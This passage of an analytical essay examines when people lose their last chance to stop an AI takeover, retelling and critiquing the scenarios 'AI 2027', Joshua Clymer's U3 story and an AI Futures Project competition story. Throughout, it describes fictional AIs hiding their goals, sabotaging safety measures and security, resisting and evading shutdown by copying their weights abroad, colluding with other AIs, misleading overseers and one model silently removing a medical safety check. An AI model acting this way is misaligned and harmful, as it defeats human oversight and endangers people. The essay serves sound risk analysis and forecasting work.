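People can also try to move the knowledge date earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's interview *Q&A* (2026) describes a framework for tracking early signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers before the point of no return. This would help most if the policymakers had someone other than the AI to explain the signs.

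### *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed takeover scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs. It is about two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and has two endings. The table follows the one in which AI takes over.

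| When | What happens | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Officials and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centers | Switch the AI off |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person, secretly works against OpenBrain while running its cybersecurity | Switch it off, if they believe the first signs of sabotage |
| October 2027 | The warnings leak, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Switch it off, but the committee has decided not to |
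| November and December 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 becomes an adviser to senior officials | Probably still "pull the plug" |
| 2028 | Agent-5 directs people who build factories, and these make a million robots a month by the end of the year | Stop work, though they have no obvious reason to |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs persuade both countries to replace them with a joint successor, which secretly serves the AIs | Almost nothing |
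| Mid-2030 | The successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | Nothing |

In *AI 2027*, people's last plausible chance to control their own future seems to come in October 2027, though the scenario gives December as "probably the last month" for it. In October, safety researchers were telling the committee to stop, and the committee was voting on whether to do so. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result. By December, the people who could have shut down Agent-5 were talking to it for hours every day and relying on it to explain what was going on.

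In the other ending, the vote goes the other way. As 80,000 Hours retells it, OpenBrain isolates every copy of Agent-4 and brings in dozens of outside researchers, who find stronger evidence of sabotage. The company then shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older, safer systems.

The committee would have voted that way only if it had known that Agent-4 was deliberately working against it, or had been willing to stop without knowing. The researchers had found that Agent-4 did some safety work better when they added random noise to the model, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that monitored its internal activity also flagged thoughts about deception and takeover, but they were known for false alarms. DeepCent was only two months behind, so America could have lost its lead if the shutdown was a mistake. The committee could have shut Agent-4 down and had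 a reasonable amount of evidence for doing so, but it decided that the risk to America's lead was too great.

The AI still needs people for most of the next two years. Its human workers build the first robot factories in 2028, and people realise only in 2029 that they are obsolete. The substitution date therefore comes more than a year after the last real chance to stop the takeover. Human leverage still affects Agent-5's choices. In December 2027 it considers an open coup but thinks people could probably still switch it off, so it gains power through advice and lobbying instead.

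Critics disagree with several parts of the story, but the speed of AI progress matters most for late intervention. In the story, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in nine months, from March to December 2027. Some of the experts in the 80,000 Hours video expect a longer gap between AI that automates research engineering and AI that is radically superhuman. *AI 2027* allows for progress up to about five times slower or faster, so the nine-month step could take anywhere from less than two months to nearly four years. At the slowest pace, the committee would have had about ten months after its vote to collect more evidence and vote again.

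Another critic in the video argues that the public would never accept either ending. The public in the story is already furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause, but the committee carries on. This is believable over two months, but less so over longer periods, because the public would have more time to force a change.

The scenario's rate of robot production is also open to doubt. It reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028, while Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030. But slower production would do little to change the outcome. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI to become superintelligent inside the companies while most people are still doing their jobs much as they do today, and that the robots come afterwards. If the factories had taken ten years longer, people would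 have spent those years working for an AI that the government already trusted. The extra time would have helped them only if they had used it to find out what the AI was doing.

The team has since moved its dates later but kept most of the scenario. It had called 2027 the most likely single year, though its median forecasts were already somewhat later. In July 2025, it moved its median forecast for a superhuman coder another year and a half later. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published more methods for forecasting when AI will automate coding. A later date for powerful AI gives people more time to prepare, but it doesn't lengthen the time between the first clear evidence and the last chance to act. That depends on how fast AI improves once it starts speeding up its own development.

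Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group has also proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would make it harder for a single 6–4 vote to decide the outcome, though something could also go wrong at more companies.

### A hidden attack within two years

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025), is a faster and more violent story. It begins in early 2025 with AI models that can operate computers. Their developer uses them to build a much more powerful successor, U3, which repeatedly improves itself and takes over the company's research. People worry that they can't understand how U3 thinks, but the company ignores most of these worries because of commercial and geopolitical competition. Meanwhile, U3 develops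 its own goals and pretends to cooperate.

Once U3 is superintelligent, it secretly gains control of its developer's computers and sabotages the safety measures. It spreads copies of itself around the world, including to rival countries and to networks that no government controls. It then uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, and releases biological weapons while they are fighting. Some of these are mirror life, organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Society collapses, and U3 outgrows what is left of the world's governments, using hidden industrial bases it had prepared and the help of human collaborators. Finally, it confines the few survivors to places it manages.

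The last good chance to stop U3 comes while it still runs only on computers that its developer really controls. After that, a shutdown order might not work, and once copies are running abroad, it wouldn't be enough. To justify a shutdown on the evidence, the company would have had to know what U3 wanted, but U3 was hiding its goals and nobody could follow its reasoning. The company could have reached the same decision more easily with a rule that no model may run its research unless staff can understand the model's reasoning, because it already knew that it didn't understand U3.

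Governments still have most of their formal leverage when the war begins. They control power grids and armies and can close data centers, but each government is now using these powers against the other. Participants in RAND's exercise faced a similar conflict between fighting China and working with it. The fabricated intelligence in Clymer's story brings the knowledge date forward for both sides at once, without changing what either can physically do.

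AI Impacts and Lee would find the hidden bases the hardest part of the scenario to accept. U3 kills most of the people who run power stations and chip factories within about two years of the first models that could use a computer. Its bases would need at least a data center, a power plant, a way to make robots, and either a few dozen very good robots or enough people to do the same work. Today's robots aren't good enough, so the bases would depend almost entirely on the collaborators.

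U3 could go for many years without a chip factory. A base that ran 10,000 accelerators could in principle take spares from the world's abandoned data centers, which would hold about 2,000 times as many, though somebody would have to fetch and install them.

Outgrowing the surviving governments would be harder, because that requires new industry. U3 would have to order equipment that takes a long time to arrive, such as large transformers, long before the attack, while posing as an ordinary business. It could buy a few power plants and data centers this way without attracting attention, but hiding an industry large enough to beat every surviving government seems much less plausible. So the attack could happen roughly as described and still leave U3 with a few vulnerable bases, a small human staff it couldn't do without, and many angry survivors.

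### A shutdown that comes weeks too late

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a story the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, people do shut the AI down. The story changes two of the main assumptions of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only a month behind it, and Agent-4 acts first when it expects its developer to discover its goals and switch it off. The story also assumes that the American government is somewhat more competent and that AI is slightly easier to align.

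The first warning comes in May or June 2027. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medicine. To make the software faster, the model removes a safety check, and four patients die of overdoses. The model's records show that it had identified the risk but didn't mention it. NeuroMorph withdraws the model, and Congress requires companies to give their models to the government for testing and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. OpenBrain continues its own work.

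In September, OpenBrain's researchers collect evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them, which Agent-4 has planned for. Chinese hackers often try to steal OpenBrain's models, and Agent-4 helps run the company's cybersecurity, so in early October it lets them succeed and covers their tracks. In China, the stolen copy allies with DeepCent's own misaligned model, Deep-1.

Later that month, the American government has Agent-4 and Elaris's model test each other. The results are ambiguous, but experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy. DeepCent is also nervous and starts freezing its own copies, but before it finishes, Agent-4 sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud companies around the world. In November, Agent-4 is still free and is deciding whether to take over the world or make a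 deal with humanity.

A reader's comment on the scenario describes a treaty that a new superintelligence enforces. Agent-4 may use at most 25 percent of the resources in space and DeepCent's model at most 50 percent, and people get a share of the rest. Even if that counts as a failed takeover, the two AIs could still use up to three quarters of the resources.

America's last chance to stop Agent-4 without another country's help comes in September, before the theft. Officials would have to know by then that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and that it is handling security. They learn the first about a month later and never learn the second. Agent-4 survives the shutdown in this scenario because the substitution date for OpenBrain's data centers has already passed, so it can run elsewhere.

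China had its own chance in October, but DeepCent would have had to delete Agent-4 at once and stop using Deep-1. Instead, its experts asked Deep-1 to help them interpret the American test results, and Deep-1 encouraged them to doubt that Agent-4 was dangerous. They would have needed to know that Deep-1, their main adviser, was on Agent-4's side. The two governments made their decisions separately, but this helped only in America, where officials used a rival company's model to examine Agent-4.

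In the most substantial objection in the comments, one reader asks how the world gets from companies that own computers, and grow by attracting investment, to AIs that control the computers directly. Another reader replies that this happens once the AI has enough military power on its side to stop anyone from taking the resources back. That seems right, and it means the AIs still have a lot to do in November. Agent-4 has a few scattered copies, and its ally runs in data centers that the Chinese government could close. If officials in Beijing learned about the alliance then, they could probably do Agent-4 serious harm.

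### Common errors

One error in judging late intervention is to treat an AI's dependence on people as their control over it. In mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs large numbers of people in its factory zones to do work it can't yet do for itself. But these workers came for the high pay, think they are helping their country, and take their instructions from Agent-5 through their phones and glasses. For them to have control, somebody they trust would have to tell them to stop, and most of them would have to listen.

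In *AI 2027*, the vote that mattered takes place more than two and a half years before the attack that kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Counting back from the disaster would wrongly suggest that people could still have prevented it in 2029.

People can also lose an advantage without any visible sign. Nobody notices the theft of Agent-4, and December 2027 in *AI 2027* is a cheerful month, with a booming economy and friendlier politics. People can lose the will to shut an AI down without announcing it or even realising it. They can check by holding drills. If a government asks a utility to practise disconnecting a data center for an hour, and the utility, the owner and the ministry all find reasons to refuse, the will date has probably passed for a real shutdown too.

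Pessimists also make mistakes. They sometimes treat the loss of one source of leverage over an AI as the loss of all of them. Once Agent-4's weights had reached China, America could no longer stop it alone, but Agent-4 still depended on an AI ally that China could switch off. Pessimists may also assume that an AI that can think of a plan can carry it out on schedule, when the plan may depend on hundreds of collaborators and an electrical transformer that arrives two years late.

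A detailed story can seem more likely than it is, because each detail makes it easier to imagine. If a scenario has eight stages, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole sequence has about a 17 percent chance. Critics can make the opposite mistake by dismissing a takeover because one route to it fails. Showing that U3 couldn't hide a robot industry rules out that route, but U3 might not need to hide its factories if it could get people to build them openly.

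Finally, some of these dates can be changed, though people often estimate them as if they were fixed. Substitution dates are the hardest to move because they depend largely on how fast the robotics and chip industries grow. The will and knowledge dates are easier to move. Practice at working without AI makes a shutdown less frightening, and a regulator with its own experts doesn't have to ask the AI whether the AI is safe. In the invented table, delaying the will date for electricity by two years would move the last chance to stop the AI from year 5 to year 6.
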